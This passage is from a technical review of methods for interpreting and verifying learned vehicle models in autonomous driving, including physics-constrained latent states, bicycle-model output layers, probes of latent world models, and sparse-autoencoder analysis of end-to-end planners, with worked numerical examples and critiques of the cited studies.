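| Pole length | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
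| Cart mass | 1.00 | 1.270 | 1.328 |
| Force on the cart | 10.00 | 12.711 | 13.280 |
| Lander, main engine | 13.00 | 13.095 | 13.961 |
| Lander, side engine | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.547 |
| Donkey Car, length | 3.68 | 3.684 | 3.816 |

With accurate labels, both masses and the force are 27% too high. The reason is in the Cart Pole equations, where they appear only in ratios such as

$$\frac{F + m_p\, l\, \dot\theta^2 \sin\theta}{m_p + m_c}.$$

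Here $F$ is the force, $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of the pole and cart, $l$ is the pole's length and $\dot\theta$ is its angular velocity. Multiplying $F$, $m_p$ and $m_c$ by 1.27 leaves the motion unchanged, so no recording of the motion can determine them separately. This ambiguity made the simpler models' masses about four to five times too large. The design reduced that factor but did not avoid the ambiguity, although the paper credits it with doing so. The pole's length is a better test because the motion does determine it. The design clearly succeeded on this test, whereas the simpler models learned lengths of about 2.5 instead of the true value of 0.5.

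The agreement between 3.684 and 3.68 for the car's length is weak evidence, although it looks like the most relevant success. The revised paper states that the Donkey Car has no true parameters to compare with, because the simulator's physics engine governs its motion.

Real cars have the same kind of ambiguity. The heading equation depends on $\tan\delta_s$ and $L$ only through their ratio, $\tan\delta_s / L$, so if a badly calibrated sensor makes $\tan\delta_s$ 5% too large, the model will learn an axle distance $L$ that is 5% too long and still predict the path correctly. Comparing the learned distance with a tape measurement reveals the calibration error.

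### No safety check yet

Mao and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use the predicted state to detect that a vehicle is about to enter an occupied lane, and intervene. They don't report building such a monitor or verifying the learned state. The Donkey Car's state describes only the car itself, so the monitor would need another source to determine whether the lane is occupied.

The named state does let an engineer calculate what the monitor would need. Take the tolerances from the lane-keeping example, 0.2 m for the offset and 0.02 rad for the heading. At 20 m/s, looking two seconds ahead on a straight road, the forecast of the sideways position can be wrong by about

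$$0.2 + 20 \times 2 \times 0.02 = 1.0 \text{ m}.$$

A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the prediction error is larger than that, the monitor could raise an alarm for a centred car, even with flawless equations. Looking one second ahead reduces the error to 0.6 m, which is within that margin. The paper acknowledges that errors in the encoded state compound over long horizons, and this calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly.

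Leakage is less of a concern here than in a concept bottleneck, because the bicycle equations use every decimal as part of a position or a speed. The learned image decoder could still use hidden information, but the forecast state doesn't pass through it.

Peper and colleagues propose four design principles, two of which bear directly on checking. One is that the latent state should respond to changes in the image as a person would expect. Brightening the scene should leave the encoded position unchanged, and shifting the vehicle in the image by a known distance should shift the encoded position by the same distance. They add a penalty for violations to the training loss, which reduced prediction errors in Lunar Lander but had less effect in Cart Pole. Engineers could also use this principle to test a finished encoder. The test needs no position labels, but it wouldn't catch a constant offset,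 because a position that is always 5 m off still shifts by the correct distance.

The other principle is to generate an image in parts, with a separate small decoder for each object, because verification tools can't handle one large decoder. In Cart Pole, three decoders had 28% fewer parameters than a single one but an 81% higher image error. In Lunar Lander, they had 78% fewer parameters and a 63% higher error, and the similarity score fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which overstates it. They did not verify the smaller decoders. They also say that scenes with many moving cars and pedestrians are hard to divide up, and that nobody has yet quantified the gap between such a model and the real world.

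The other two principles are to assign different functions to separate parts of the latent state and to use every available kind of label. Both reduced prediction errors, but again only in the two exercises without a road.

### A bicycle model as the last layer

The same equations can also go at the end of a network, where they turn its outputs into a path. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, did this at Uber's self-driving division to predict where other vehicles will go. Most earlier networks output a list of future positions, and other software then inferred each vehicle's heading from the direction between successive points. This works badly at low speed. A car travelling at 0.5 m/s moves 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a sideways error of 2 cm changes its inferred heading by 22 degrees.

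Cui and colleagues' network outputs an acceleration $a$ and a steering angle $\gamma$ for each of 60 time steps. A fixed layer limits them to 8 m/s² and 45 degrees in either direction and feeds them into a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. If $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the vehicle's centre to the front and rear wheels, and $\psi$ is its heading, the rates of change are

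$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\gamma\right), \quad \dot x = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \quad \dot v = a.$$

The angle $\beta$ is the difference between the direction the vehicle points and the direction its centre moves. Each new value is the old one plus its rate of change times the time step, and the next step starts from the result.

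Suppose a car has $l_f = l_r = 1.4$ m, heads along the $x$ axis at 10 m/s, and the network outputs 1 m/s² and 0.1 rad. Then $\tan\gamma = 0.1003$ and $\beta = \arctan(0.0502) = 0.0501$ rad. After 0.1 s:

- $x = 10 \times \cos(0.0501) \times 0.1 = 0.999$ m
- $y = 10 \times \sin(0.0501) \times 0.1 = 0.050$ m
- $\psi = (10/1.4) \times \sin(0.0501) \times 0.1 = 0.036$ rad, or about 2 degrees
- $v = 10 + 1 \times 0.1 = 10.1$ m/s

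The Donkey Car's equations, which lack $\beta$, would leave $y$ at zero in this first step. Neither version is wrong, because the simpler equations describe the midpoint of the rear axle and the fuller ones describe the vehicle's centre, 1.4 m further forward. A requirement on "position" has to specify the point, or the encoder and the equations may refer to different ones.

Training compares only the predicted positions with the recorded ones. Because the equations are differentiable, the training algorithm can compute how each acceleration and steering angle should change, so nobody has to label either.

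### Accuracy and feasibility

Cui and colleagues extracted 7.8 million examples of moving vehicles from 240 hours of manual driving in several US cities. They counted a predicted path as infeasible if any part of it turned more tightly than the vehicle can, which for a mid-size saloon means a radius below about 3 m. The table shows average errors for predictions six seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Position error | Heading error | Infeasible paths |
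|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, current motion continued | 10.58 m | 18.9° | 0% |
| Positions only | 4.25 m | 7.7° | 26.0% |
| Positions from a recurrent layer | 4.25 m | 7.2° | 22.9% |
| Positions and headings, independently | 4.32 m | 7.1° | 20.7% |
| Constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 m | 8.7° | 0% |
| Bicycle model | 4.21 m | 4.9° | 0% |

Adding the bicycle model left the position error practically unchanged and reduced the heading error by more than a third. Without it, the recurrent layer could in principle have learned the equations from the data, but nearly a quarter of its paths were infeasible. The choice of equations also matters, since assuming a constant turning rate and acceleration made every path feasible too but increased both errors.

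Most of the infeasible paths belonged to slow or stopping vehicles, where the inferred heading jumps about, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the predictions contained impossible swerves. The recorded positions and headings came from a tracking filter that uses the bicycle equations, so the reference data are biased towards bicycle-like motion. This probably favours the bicycle layer in the comparison, particularly on heading. Cui and colleagues also tested the system successfully in self-driving cars but give no figures.

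### What the layer guarantees

The limits hold for every input, including images unlike any in the training data. An engineer can derive the turning limit on paper. The radius of the centre's path is its speed divided by its turning rate, and the speed cancels:

$$R = \frac{v}{\dot\psi} = \frac{l_r}{\sin\beta}.$$

At the maximum steering angle of 45 degrees, $\beta = \arctan(0.5)$, so the turning radius is $R = 1.4 / 0.447 = 3.1$ m. No predicted path of this car can turn more tightly, and the speed can't change by more than 0.8 m/s per step. Verifying even a much vaguer property of Audi's waypoint network required a solver, and the result depended on a runtime monitor.

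Feasibility in this sense is still a weak requirement. The bicycle model assumes that the wheels never slip. At 20 m/s, a turning radius of 3.1 m requires a sideways acceleration of $20^2/3.1 \approx 129$ m/s², about 13 times gravity, whereas tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 1 times gravity. A better layer would make the steering limit depend on speed. If it limited sideways acceleration to 8 m/s², the turning radius at 20 m/s would be at least 50 m and the steering angle at most about 3 degrees. The equations also allow negative speeds, so the layer can predict that a braking car will start to reverse.

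The layer doesn't ensure that the network predicts the right manoeuvre. If the network predicts that a car will go straight on but the car turns left, the predicted path is smooth and feasible but wrong. An average error of 4.2 m after six seconds is more than the width of a lane, and engineers can assess it only by testing. The path also starts from the position, heading and speed supplied by the tracking system, so any error in those values carries over into every later step. In Mao and colleagues' world model, the encoder supplies the starting state, so the encoder's accuracy is the main thing left to measure.

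The guarantee also prevents the layer from predicting motion that the bicycle model excludes, such as a car sliding sideways on ice, even when the slide is clear in the sensor data. Articulated lorries need different equations. A safety case that relies on this layer therefore has to list such vehicles and road conditions, and either exclude them from the operational design domain or assign them to a different predictor.

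## Testing whether an unconstrained vehicle model keeps physical quantities

Mao and colleagues' world model reserves numbers in its latent state for position and speed. Most latent world models don't, and learn only to predict their own next latent state. In *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) trained vehicle models of this second kind and measured what the latent states contained and whether a controller could rely on the predictions.

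### Half a second of driving in 64 numbers

The data come from CarMaker, a commercial vehicle dynamics simulator, which records 22 signals every 20 ms. Six describe the motion: two position coordinates, the yaw angle (the direction the car points), forward and sideways speed, and the yaw rate. Three are the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs. The other 13 include wheel speeds, body accelerations and brake pressure.

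An encoder $e$ compresses the last half second, $H_t$, from 550 numbers (25 samples of 22 signals) into a latent state of 64. A predictor $p_h$ moves this state forward by $h$ = 0.5 or 1 second, using the commands $U$ that the driver gives in that time. Training mainly minimises

$$\big\| p_h(e(H_t),\, U) - \bar e(H_{t+h}) \big\|^2,$$

where $\bar e$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The target is the encoded version of what happened next, so no part of the loss mentions metres or radians. The loss would also be zero if the encoder gave every situation the same 64 numbers, and two further penalties prevent this by forcing the numbers to vary.

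The six simulated vehicles range from an ordinary front-wheel-drive car to an open-wheel racing car. CarMaker's automated driver drove each one around the same 2.6 km circuit at Hockenheim. Spotorno and colleagues collected two datasets, one of standard driving and one of varied driving, with different starting points and generally higher speeds. They trained models on each dataset with and without giving the predictor the future commands. In a fifth condition, the predictor received the commands, but the researchers blanked them out of the future window it had to predict. Three random seeds for each vehicle and condition gave 90 trained models.

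### Five measurements and what each can support

- **Probe accuracy.** If a probe reads the yaw rate correctly from the latent state, the latent state contains it.
- **Comparison with an untrained encoder.** The same network with its random starting weights shows how much a probe could read without any training.
- **Neighbours.** If physically similar situations have similar latent states, results from tested situations are more likely to hold for those in between.
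- **Forecast error.** A second probe converts the predicted latent state into physical units, so engineers can compare it with what the vehicle did.
- **Response to command pulses.** A controller chooses between commands by comparing their predicted results. It therefore needs the prediction to change with the command as the vehicle's motion does.

The probe and forecast scores use the coefficient of determination,

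$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat y - y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always answering the average $\bar y$. The table gives medians over the 18 models in each condition, averaged over the six motion signals.

| Training condition | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Nonlinear probe, untrained encoder | One-second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving | 0.929 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.821 |
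| Varied driving | 0.913 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.869 |
| Standard, commands hidden from predictor | 0.931 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.819 |
| Varied, commands hidden from predictor | 0.913 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.757 |
| Varied, commands blanked in target | 0.931 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.887 |

### The untrained encoder keeps slightly more

The probes could read the motion signals from every trained model, but the untrained encoder (third column) scored higher in 89 of 90 comparisons, so the probes' success is not evidence that training helped. Larger probes narrowed the median gap from 0.015 to 0.005 without closing it.

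The motion signals are among the encoder's inputs, so training only had to preserve the yaw rate. A probe trained directly on the half-second history scored 0.999. Random layers scramble this history but lose little of it, probably because samples 20 ms apart are nearly identical and 64 numbers can hold most of the differences between them.

Training can also discard a quantity. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of a real robot arm with a force sensor. A probe read the current force with an $R^2$ of 0.91 from an untrained encoder, 0.88 from a model trained to predict force, and −0.16 from a model that received the force but did not have to predict it. The last score is worse than always predicting the average. The CarMaker models had to predict encodings of windows that contain the motion signals, which may be why they kept those signals.

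A probe with a high $R^2$ can also make errors that matter on a road. In the standard-driving models, the probe's median $R^2$ for one position coordinate was 0.951, so its typical error was $\sqrt{1 - 0.951} = 0.22$ standard deviations. If positions along the circuit had a standard deviation of 200 m, that error would be 44 m, whereas the lane-keeping example required accuracy to 0.2 m.

### Similar situations and forecasts

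For each test situation, Spotorno and colleagues found the 30 most similar training situations, once by the six motion signals and once by the latent state. The two lists shared about 8 situations, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. The untrained encoder again did better, with 30% overlap against 26% for the trained models in the conditions where both were tested on the same recordings. Blanking the commands in the target raised the overlap by 5 percentage points, close to the untrained level. They suggest that command signals in the target let the predictor match it partly by copying the commands, so that it captures less of how the vehicle moves.

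When forecasting one second ahead, all 90 models predicted the latent state better than a baseline that assumed it would not change. In physical units, only 30 beat the corresponding baseline, which assumed that the six motion signals would not change. This second baseline scored 0.885, compared with a median of 0.858 for the models. At half a second, none of the models beat it.

Most of the forecast error came from the predictor. The history and commands contained enough information for a better forecast, since an ordinary network that Spotorno and colleagues trained to predict the motion signals directly from them scored 0.985 at one second. The probe was not the main source of error, since decoding the true future latent state scored about 0.981.

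### Nearly right everywhere, with the wrong slope

Even an excellent forecast would not guarantee a correct response to commands. Spotorno and colleagues illustrate this with the function

$$f_n(x) = \frac{\sin(n^2 x)}{n}.$$

The function $f_n(x) = \sin(n^2 x)/n$ never exceeds $1/n$ in size, so it approaches zero everywhere as $n$ grows. Its slope is $f_n'(x) = n\cos(n^2 x)$, which equals $n$ at $x = 0$. For $n = 100$, the function stays within 0.01 of zero but has a slope of 100 at $x = 0$.

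Suppose that turning the steering wheel by $u$ degrees moves a car $2u$ metres to the left after one second, and that a model predicts

$$\hat y = 2u - \frac{\sin(100u)}{10}.$$

The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, so it would pass a 0.2 m error limit. But its slope at $u = 0$ is $2 - 10 = -8$ metres per degree, when it should be $+2$. For a turn of 0.01 degrees to the left, the car moves 0.02 m left but the model predicts 0.064 m to the right, so a controller that uses this slope to move the car left will steer right.

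The design of the CarMaker models limits how steeply the predictor can vary, which rules out such rapid wiggles, but the predictor can still have the wrong slope. The automated driver brakes in much the same places on every lap, so the predictor can learn that the car slows down there without learning that braking slows it.

### Small pulses on the steering and pedals

To measure the slopes, Spotorno and colleagues ran the simulator repeatedly from the same starting condition and changed one command slightly for a fraction of a second. They compared the resulting change in the six motion signals with the change the model predicted. Some of these brief pulses came after the prediction began, so the model received them as future commands, while earlier ones altered the recorded history.

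Three numbers describe each comparison. The relative error is the size of the difference between the predicted response and the vehicle's response, divided by the size of the vehicle's response. The cosine is 1 if the predicted response has the same direction as the vehicle's across the six signals and 0 if its direction is unrelated. The gain is the size of the predicted response divided by the size of the vehicle's. The table gives typical values at one second.

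| Training condition | Future pulse: error | Future pulse: cosine | Future pulse: gain | History pulse: error | History pulse: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Varied driving | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Standard, commands hidden from predictor | 1 | – | 0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Varied, commands hidden from predictor | 1 | – | 0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
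| Varied, commands blanked in target | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A model that ignores a pulse has a relative error of exactly 1, as do the models without future commands. The models that received future commands had no lower error. They responded to pulses in those commands at half the correct strength or less, and mostly in the wrong direction. They responded to pulses in the history five to nine times too strongly. This pattern fits a predictor that uses past commands to infer where the car is on the circuit and gives little weight to new ones, although the study does not prove this cause.

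Part of the error comes from the probe and the encoded target. When Spotorno and colleagues decoded the true future latent states, the relative errors for future pulses were 1.7 to 2.2, although the same decoding gave accurate values. The predictor also contributed to the error. Measured in latent space, without any probe, its response to a future command was only 5% to 17% of the correct size in the two varied-driving conditions they compared.

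The network trained directly on the motion signals did better on direction, with a cosine of 0.76, but overestimated the size. It was trained on the same laps, so some of the error probably comes from the data. The obvious remedy to test is training on recordings in which the commands vary independently of the driver's habits.

These results cover 87 of 144 combinations of pulse and forecast time. In 18 others, the pulse came too late to affect the half-second forecast, and in the remaining 39 the simulator gave no stable slope to compare with.

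### Choosing among nearby commands

Spotorno and colleagues then used the models to choose commands in 40 cases. In each case, a model picked from five to seven slightly different commands the one whose predicted result was closest to a reference run. They scored the choice by normalised regret, which is 0 for the best available command and 1 for the worst. If three commands have true costs of 4, 5 and 9, picking the second gives a regret of $(5-4)/(9-4) = 0.2$.

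The varied-driving models had an average regret of 0.549, or 0.575 with commands blanked in the target. Leaving the original command unchanged had an average regret of 0.194 and did better for every vehicle in both conditions.

Wrong slopes cause only part of this regret, because a forecast that is off by the same amount for every command can also change which command looks closest to the reference. Removing that constant error lowered regret to 0.373, still nearly twice that of doing nothing. The score doesn't measure how much the poor choices would matter on the road. The commands differed by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so the best and worst may lead to almost the same place. But a controller repeats such choices many times a second, and nobody has yet tested these models in closed loop.

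### Correcting the response

The researchers also tried to correct the slopes. They froze the encoder and probe and trained only the predictor for 80 more steps on the measured pulse responses, then tested it at a different point on the circuit. The table gives median ratios of the error after this training to the error before it.

| Additional training | Response error | One-second forecast error |
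|---|---|---|
| Match responses in physical units | 0.785 | 3.59 |
| Match responses in latent space | 0.891 | 1.49 |
| Match responses and preserve old forecasts | 0.844 | 1.07 |

The first two versions improved the response but worsened the forecast in all 12 models tested. The version that penalized changes to old forecasts removed most of the added forecast error, though the error still doubled in one model. Spotorno and colleagues added this version after seeing the trade-off and treat it as exploratory. The conflict probably comes from training, since a perfect vehicle model would have both the right values and slopes.

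Another option is to freeze the forecaster, so that its forecasts do not change, and train a separate output to predict the effects of commands. Tan and colleagues did this for a simulated robot finger pushing objects. Training the new output directly on the difference between two actions, instead of on future latent states, reduced the error in the predicted effect from 0.34 to 0.19. Their model received each object's true position and speed, which a driving function would have to estimate.

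### Writing a requirement on a probe's output

Suppose a requirement states that a probe must read the yaw rate from the latent state to within 0.01 rad/s of the measured value. Passing shows that the latent state preserves an input. An untrained encoder might also pass, so passing is no evidence that the model has learned how vehicles move. The requirement also doesn't test the predictor. On varied driving, giving the predictor the future commands raised the forecast's $R^2$ by 0.067 on average but changed the probe's score by only 0.003.

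A monitor that needs the present yaw rate can get it more simply and accurately from the sensor than from a probe. A probe is useful when the quantity is not among the inputs, as with speed in a camera-only model.

A requirement on the decoded forecast is closer to what a controller needs, but the steering example would satisfy it despite a slope of the wrong sign. Engineers therefore need a third requirement, on how the forecast changes with the steering input. For example, it might state that when the steering wheel turns one degree further for half a second, the predicted change in yaw rate must be within 20% of the measured change. In a simulator, they can test this exactly by running the same situation with and without the steering pulse. On a test track, no two runs start identically, so the pulse must be large enough for its effect to stand out from the variation between runs.

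Making a quantity easier to read from a model does not make the model's forecasts depend on it as strongly as they should. When Tan and colleagues added training targets that depend on the drag slowing each object, the probe's $R^2$ for drag rose from 0.06 to 0.41, but the forecasts' dependence on drag rose only from 7% to 12% of its true strength.

### A scenario generator with readable speeds and obscure timing

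*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) examines a different kind of model, one that generates traffic manoeuvres for simulation tests. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Mercedes-Benz, trained a variational autoencoder on about 44,600 manoeuvres, such as a car cutting in, from German motorways. The autoencoder compresses each manoeuvre into ten numbers. It is "guided" because training assigns one of the ten to the type of manoeuvre and leaves the other nine free.

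They divided each manoeuvre into phases before, during and after the sideways movement, and probed for 12 quantities:

| Quantity | Linear probe $R^2$ | Nonlinear probe $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position, start and end | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Speed, start and end | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Total change in speed | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Average sideways speed | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Acceleration before, during, after | 0.20, 0.54, 0.24 | 0.63, 0.67, 0.50 |
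| Duration before, during, after | 0.10, 0.07, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.66 |

The start and end values are almost perfectly readable, but a linear probe recovers hardly anything about the durations. The nonlinear probe recovers about half of their variation, so some of the information is encoded nonlinearly. Scores for derived quantities can be misleading. The average sideways speed is the sideways distance divided by the duration of the movement, yet it scores 0.81 while the duration scores 0.07. Its score must come mostly from the distance and direction, so it is not evidence that the model represents how quickly a car cuts in.

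The acceleration scores may understate how well the model encodes acceleration, because the probe is scored against inaccurate labels. The labels assume constant acceleration within each phase, and this assumption fits the recorded speeds poorly, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.21.

Mammen and colleagues compared their probes with probes on random vectors, which scored about zero. Random vectors contain no information about the manoeuvre, so they are much easier to beat than an untrained encoder. Their other baseline, principal component analysis, is more demanding, though it compresses the recordings by a fixed linear formula and learns nothing about driving. The autoencoder's best single number beat the best principal component on the start and end values, scoring 0.76 against 0.68 for starting position, for example. The best principal component did better on the change in speed, scoring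 0.77 against 0.50.

They also changed the ten numbers one at a time and measured the generated manoeuvres. One number clearly controlled speed and another the final position, but doubling a change did not reliably double its effect. Across all manoeuvre types, even fourth-degree polynomials explained only 34% to 77% of the variation in the responses. As in the CarMaker models, a quantity that a linear probe estimates accurately can still respond irregularly to attempts to control it.

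### From recorded signals to camera images

One automated driver drove the CarMaker models around one circuit, in one simulator, with noise-free signals. The test laps used new starting points and speeds on the same road, so a probe could partly estimate position from the circuit's regularities. Spotorno and colleagues measured most pulse responses in one situation per vehicle, although responses were also weak in a second situation.

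None of the models received camera images, the input that would change the retention result most. With images, speed is not given as an input, so the encoder has to infer it from several frames. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied this in three simple control tasks. Probes recovered positions about equally well from models trained on images and models trained on the simulator's physical state, but they recovered velocities clearly less accurately from the models trained on images.

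In one of these tasks, Cart Pole, they compared the latent states that the model TD-MPC2 predicted ten steps ahead with the encodings of what then happened. The $R^2$ was 0.97 when the model received the physical state and 0.30 when it received images. Supplying the true velocities alongside the images raised it to 0.81 but hardly changed how well the model controlled the cart. Good control therefore doesn't prove that latent predictions are accurate, at least for models trained on the task's reward.

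Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested the limits of probes. They gave a controller the exact physical state and added noise only to the equations that predicted the next state. The probes still scored a perfect 1, but the controller performed worse as the noise increased.

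## Separating the features of end-to-end planners, during and after training

A probe can only detect quantities that someone has labeled. An end-to-end planner may depend on others, and a single activation in one of its layers often responds to several of them. Researchers have tried to separate these mixed features without concept labels, either by adding a term to the training loss or by rewriting a trained layer's activations in a form that is easier to interpret.

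### A loss that spreads features over the image

A convolutional image network produces feature maps, which are grids of values over the image, one for each learned filter. If many maps respond to the same places, it is hard to tell what each one contributes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a diversity loss to TCP, a planner that drives from a single front camera and learns by imitating an expert program in the CARLA simulator. For the value $m^l_{ij}$ of map $l$ at position $(i,j)$, they compute

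$$\hat s^l_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}, \qquad L_{div} = -\sum_{ij}\max_l \hat s^l_{ij}.$$

The first fraction turns each map into shares that add up to 1. The second gives less weight to maps whose average value $\bar f_l$ is low. The loss falls when different maps have their largest shares in different places.

If two equally strong maps over two positions both have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger share is 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, so the loss is −1.0. If the second map has shares of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the larger share is 0.9 at both positions and the loss is −1.8. Nothing in the formula refers to pedestrians or traffic lights, so the maps could just as well separate the left half of a car from its right half.

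The table compares TCP with and without the loss. The driving score combines route completion with an infraction factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation.

| | TCP | TCP with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| LAV routes: driving score | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| LAV routes: completion | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| LAV routes: infraction factor | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| CARLA Leaderboard: driving score | 58.6 | 70.7 |
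| CARLA Leaderboard: completion | 83.1% | 95.6% |
| CARLA Leaderboard: infraction factor | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Much of the gain comes from completing more of each route. Red-light violations on the LAV routes fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per km, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the rise to the original TCP's hesitant driving, which incidentally met the simulator's stopping rule more often. The loss also raised the driving score of a second planner, TransFuser, from 19.7 to 29.6.

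It is less clear how much of this comes from diversity. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried six weights for the loss, each a tenth of the one before. The driving scores on the LAV routes were, in that order, 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Four of the six are below plain TCP's 53.1, and there is no trend, so chance differences between training runs may account for much of the variation. Choosing the best weight on these routes also favours the new loss there. The Leaderboard's result is better evidence because its routes are secret. But TCP's own Leaderboard score varies by more than the 12-point gain depending on who trains it. Its developers reported 69, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn got 58.6 and another team got 48.

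To test interpretability, they made heat maps of the image regions to which the image encoder's last layer responds most, and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in four simulated towns. The heat maps covered 27% to 33% of the boxes' area with the diversity loss and 6% to 9% without it. However, only 1% to 2% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes in either case. If the boxes total 1,000 pixels and 2% of the highlighting lies inside them, a heat map must have 4,500 pixels to cover 9% of the boxes' area and 15,000 to cover 30%. The heat maps must therefore have become roughly three times larger, and larger heat maps cover more of everything in the image. Their overlap with pavements also rose, from 0.04 to 0.21 in one town.

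They also correlated the amount of highlighting with the steering command and took a positive correlation as evidence that the network attends to relevant cues. But steering commands are negative in one direction and positive in the other, so the sign of the correlation shows only whether highlighting increases in left or right turns.

The new loss may well have improved the driving, but it did not give engineers a feature they could write a requirement for, because nobody has established what the individual maps represent.

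### Rewriting a layer with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder leaves the planner frozen and describes a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An encoder turns the layer's output $x$ into one activation for each entry. In the TopK version, only the $k$ largest activations survive and the rest become zero. The dictionary $D$ then turns the remaining activations $z$ back into an approximation of $x$, and training minimises

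$$\|x - Dz\|^2.$$

Unlike a concept embedding, which needs labelled examples for training, a dictionary needs only recorded layer outputs, and people interpret its entries afterwards. Dictionary learning is based on the idea that networks store more features in a layer than the layer's output has numbers, so each number takes part in several features.

In an invented example, a layer has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "car ahead" is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, "red light" is $(1,\ 0)$ and "left bend" is $(0,\ 1)$. The layer outputs $(2.2,\ 1.6)$. The first number alone does not reveal whether there is a red light, because a car ahead raises it too. Suppose the encoder's activations are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. With $k = 2$, the smallest becomes zero, and the sum is

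$$2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 1.0 \times (1,\ 0) = (2.2,\ 1.6).$$

The description is now "car ahead, strongly, and red light". To switch off "red light", an engineer sets its activation to zero and passes $(1.2,\ 1.6)$ to the rest of the network. If the planner then drives on instead of stopping, the "red light" entry influenced the decision.

### Where the autoencoder sits in GTRS and iPad

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two planners that score candidate trajectories and follow the best one. GTRS (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*) scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and 100 that it generates for the scene. It has a separate head for each part of the driving score, such as collisions or traffic lights. iPad (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly refines its own set of candidates and gives each one a single overall score.

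Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring module, where the planner has one list of numbers for each candidate trajectory on which the scores depend. They trained 12 autoencoders on GTRS and chose a TopK dictionary with 256 entries, of which 64 can be active at once. It had no unused entries, and its individual entries tracked speed, acceleration and the navigation command better than those of the other dictionaries. But explaining one trajectory's score may mean reading 64 active entries.

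They combined four ways of finding out what an entry means:

- They looked at the scenes in which the entry is most active.
- They grouped entries that are active in the same scenes. One group covers intersections and lane markings, another covers following other traffic, and a third covers straight roads.
- They traced the entry's contribution to the score back to the camera image, which produces a heat map.
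- They removed one camera or one vehicle signal at a time and recorded which entries changed.

The heat maps can mislead because an entry for lighting or weather has no particular location, and because the image network in GTRS tends to highlight the centre of the picture whatever the entry represents. Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that some entries have no well-defined meaning and that naming every entry is generally not feasible.

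An active entry does not necessarily favour the chosen trajectory. In one scene, the car drives straight on behind another vehicle. An entry for yellow road markings at left turns is highly active because a left turn is possible there, but it counts against driving straight on.

To link entries to score heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate each influence from the gradient, which is fast. For the strongest candidates, they replace the entry's activation with its average over the dataset and measure the change in each head's output:

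$$I_{h,i} = \text{average of } \big|f_h(z) - f_h(z \text{ with } z_i \text{ replaced by } \bar z_i)\big|.$$

If replacing the "car ahead" activation changes the traffic-light score from 0.90 to 0.75, its influence in that scene is 0.15. For each head, only links stronger than a chosen fraction of the strongest link are kept.

### Cars ahead and traffic lights

Several entries respond to a vehicle in front, but they differ in the distance, type and colour of vehicle they respond to. These entries influenced every score head in GTRS. Some of these links make sense. A car ahead limits progress, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that the entries influenced the collision heads substantially more for trajectories that would hit that car.

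The entries also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the recordings, where a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light. A planner that relies on this correlation might misjudge a red light when its own car is first in the queue.

The measurement does not show that this happens. The entries influence the score, but the head may also respond correctly to the light itself. The benchmark is little help, because the planner's traffic-light score was already 0.999 out of 1. Engineers would need pairs of scenes with the same red light, one with a car in front and one without, to check whether the head still penalises trajectories that cross the line. The dictionary gives them a reason to run this test that the overall score would not have given them.

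### A camera that iPad does not use

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera image from iPad's input, the planner's activations did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction to that camera. This is the most solid finding in the study because it does not depend on interpreting any entry. A safety case therefore could not cite the rear camera as protection against a car approaching from behind during a lane change.

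They suspect that the training data never required the rear camera and that other planners trained on NAVSIM's recordings may behave the same way. iPad's design suggests another explanation. According to Guo and colleagues, the planner collects image features around the places where its candidate trajectories appear in each camera view. Forward trajectories will rarely appear in the rear view. If that is the cause, more varied training data would not be enough, and the developers would have to change how the planner samples images.

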